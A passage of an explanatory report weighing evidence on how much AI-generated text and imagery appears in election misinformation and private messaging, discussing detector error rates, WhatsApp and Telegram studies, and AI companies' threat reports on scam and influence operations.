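Their result rules out little, especially if reviewers miss most AI-written messages. Suppose 1,000 of the viral items were texts and reviewers identified none as AI-written. If they could recognise every AI-written message, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% were AI-written. If they could recognise only one in ten, the upper limit would be about 3%.

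The other problem is that the images date from mid-2024, and image generators have since become better and easier to use. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Every AI tool tested produced convincing false election content, and most chatbots failed to recognise fake images, even ones they had made themselves. A repeat of the Uttar Pradesh study with chatbots as filters could therefore miss more AI images than the original did, and it would need a new correction.

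### The nearest measurement of text

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Speculation*, come closest to measuring AI-written text in rumours. They ran two trained detectors on social media posts that fact-checkers had matched to claims they had investigated. The detectors flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from early 2024.

Macko and colleagues conclude that AI wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts, because at least 93% of their detectors' flags were correct in benchmark tests. But AI had written at least half of the texts in those benchmarks, and a flag is more likely to be wrong when AI text is rarer. The detectors flagged 0.93% of posts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so about half of the flags in 2023 could be wrong.

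The detectors also miss a lot. On a benchmark of social media posts, they caught only half of the AI-written ones. A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error:

AI share ≈ (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the 2021 figure is the false positive rate and the detectors caught 50% of AI text in real posts, the AI share was about 1.9% in 2023 and 2.5% in early 2024. If they caught only 20%, the 2024 share was 6.4%. The rise after ChatGPT's release is good evidence that AI text was becoming more common in these posts, but the level is very uncertain.

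These figures cover social media posts whose claims fact-checkers had singled out, not messages in encrypted chats. Fewer than 1,000 of the posts came from Telegram. The detectors flagged just over 1.7% of those, or at most about 17 posts, and several of these could be false alarms.

Counting AI-run accounts on Telegram would be difficult too. In a test described in *TeleTwin* (2026), researchers planted AI-written campaigns among ordinary channels. When the campaign channels posted their message four times a day, a detector that compared the meaning of posts could find 80% of them while wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of ordinary channels. When a less active campaign wrote in the voices of different personas, the detector had to wrongly flag 16.6% of ordinary channels to find 80% of the campaign's. The error rate also differed between groups, at 30% for "alternative-geopolitics" channels and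 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones, so a count made this way would partly measure political viewpoint.

Researchers have had more success with academic papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) concludes that around 10% of papers published in 2024 show signs of AI involvement. Papers are public and dated, so researchers can compare the style of thousands published before and after ChatGPT's release without having to reliably tell whether any single paper used AI.

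The same approach might work for chats. Researchers could compare the vocabulary in the public-group texts from India's 2019 election, which predate chatbots, with the vocabulary in similar groups today. That would give an estimate for public political groups, though not for family chats.

### What AI companies' threat reports can see

AI companies can read some of the text their models write as it is generated. Their threat reports describe accounts they have banned for scams or covert propaganda, and some of these reports mention messaging apps. A Cambodian network that wrote to victims on WhatsApp and Telegram ran romance, fake investment and fake police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

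The company can see what users of accounts like these asked for and what its model wrote, but not how many messages the scammers sent, who received them or whether anyone forwarded them.

An AI provider may not see most of a campaign's content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what the centre published seemed to be original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for.

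Internal reports can contain claims about a campaign's reach, but operators have a reason to exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI can check some claims against the open web. For example, an Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, and anyone can look those articles up. OpenAI would have no similar way to check a claim that a text went viral in WhatsApp groups.

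Threat reports are therefore good evidence that people use chatbots to write messages for encrypted apps, but they can't show what share of messages that is. Fact-checkers' counts have a similar limit. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Brazilian agency Lupa found AI in 282 of 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps. That 90% share can't be applied to ordinary messages, because Lupa counted only suspicious items, most of them deepfakes. Facebook and Instagram accounted for 264 of the items, so at most 50 came from all other networks and messaging apps combined, if Lupa counted each item once.

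### Was the problem overstated, or did the studies miss it?

Some researchers accept the low figures as accurate. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that current concerns are "overblown in light of the available evidence". For images, the Uttar Pradesh study supports this view. It covered thousands of groups during a national election in which many people had expected a flood of deepfakes, and even the upper bound of its confidence interval is below 2%. Human-made misinformation was far more common in the 2019 public groups, at 13% of images, though the two samples aren't directly comparable.

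Researchers may instead have looked where AI was least likely to matter. In *Democracy vs Deepfakes*, DiResta (2026) argues that AI is neither an "apocalypse" nor "just noise". She notes that more than 50 million AI-generated voice calls reportedly went out in two months around the same Indian election. A sample of WhatsApp images would miss those calls, as well as a scammer's one-to-one messages and Anita's notice.

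Garimella argues that widely shared content would have turned up in his sample of viral posts. That argument is reasonable for a picture that thousands of people forward unchanged, but less so for text. A chatbot can word the same false claim differently for every recipient, so no single version is forwarded many times. Garimella expects this kind of personal targeting to be AI's main political value.

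The evidence is strong enough to reject the fear that recognisable AI images flooded large WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh in 2024. The low numbers for text do not show that little of it is AI-generated, because no study has tested a random sample of private messages with a method known to recognise AI writing in such messages.
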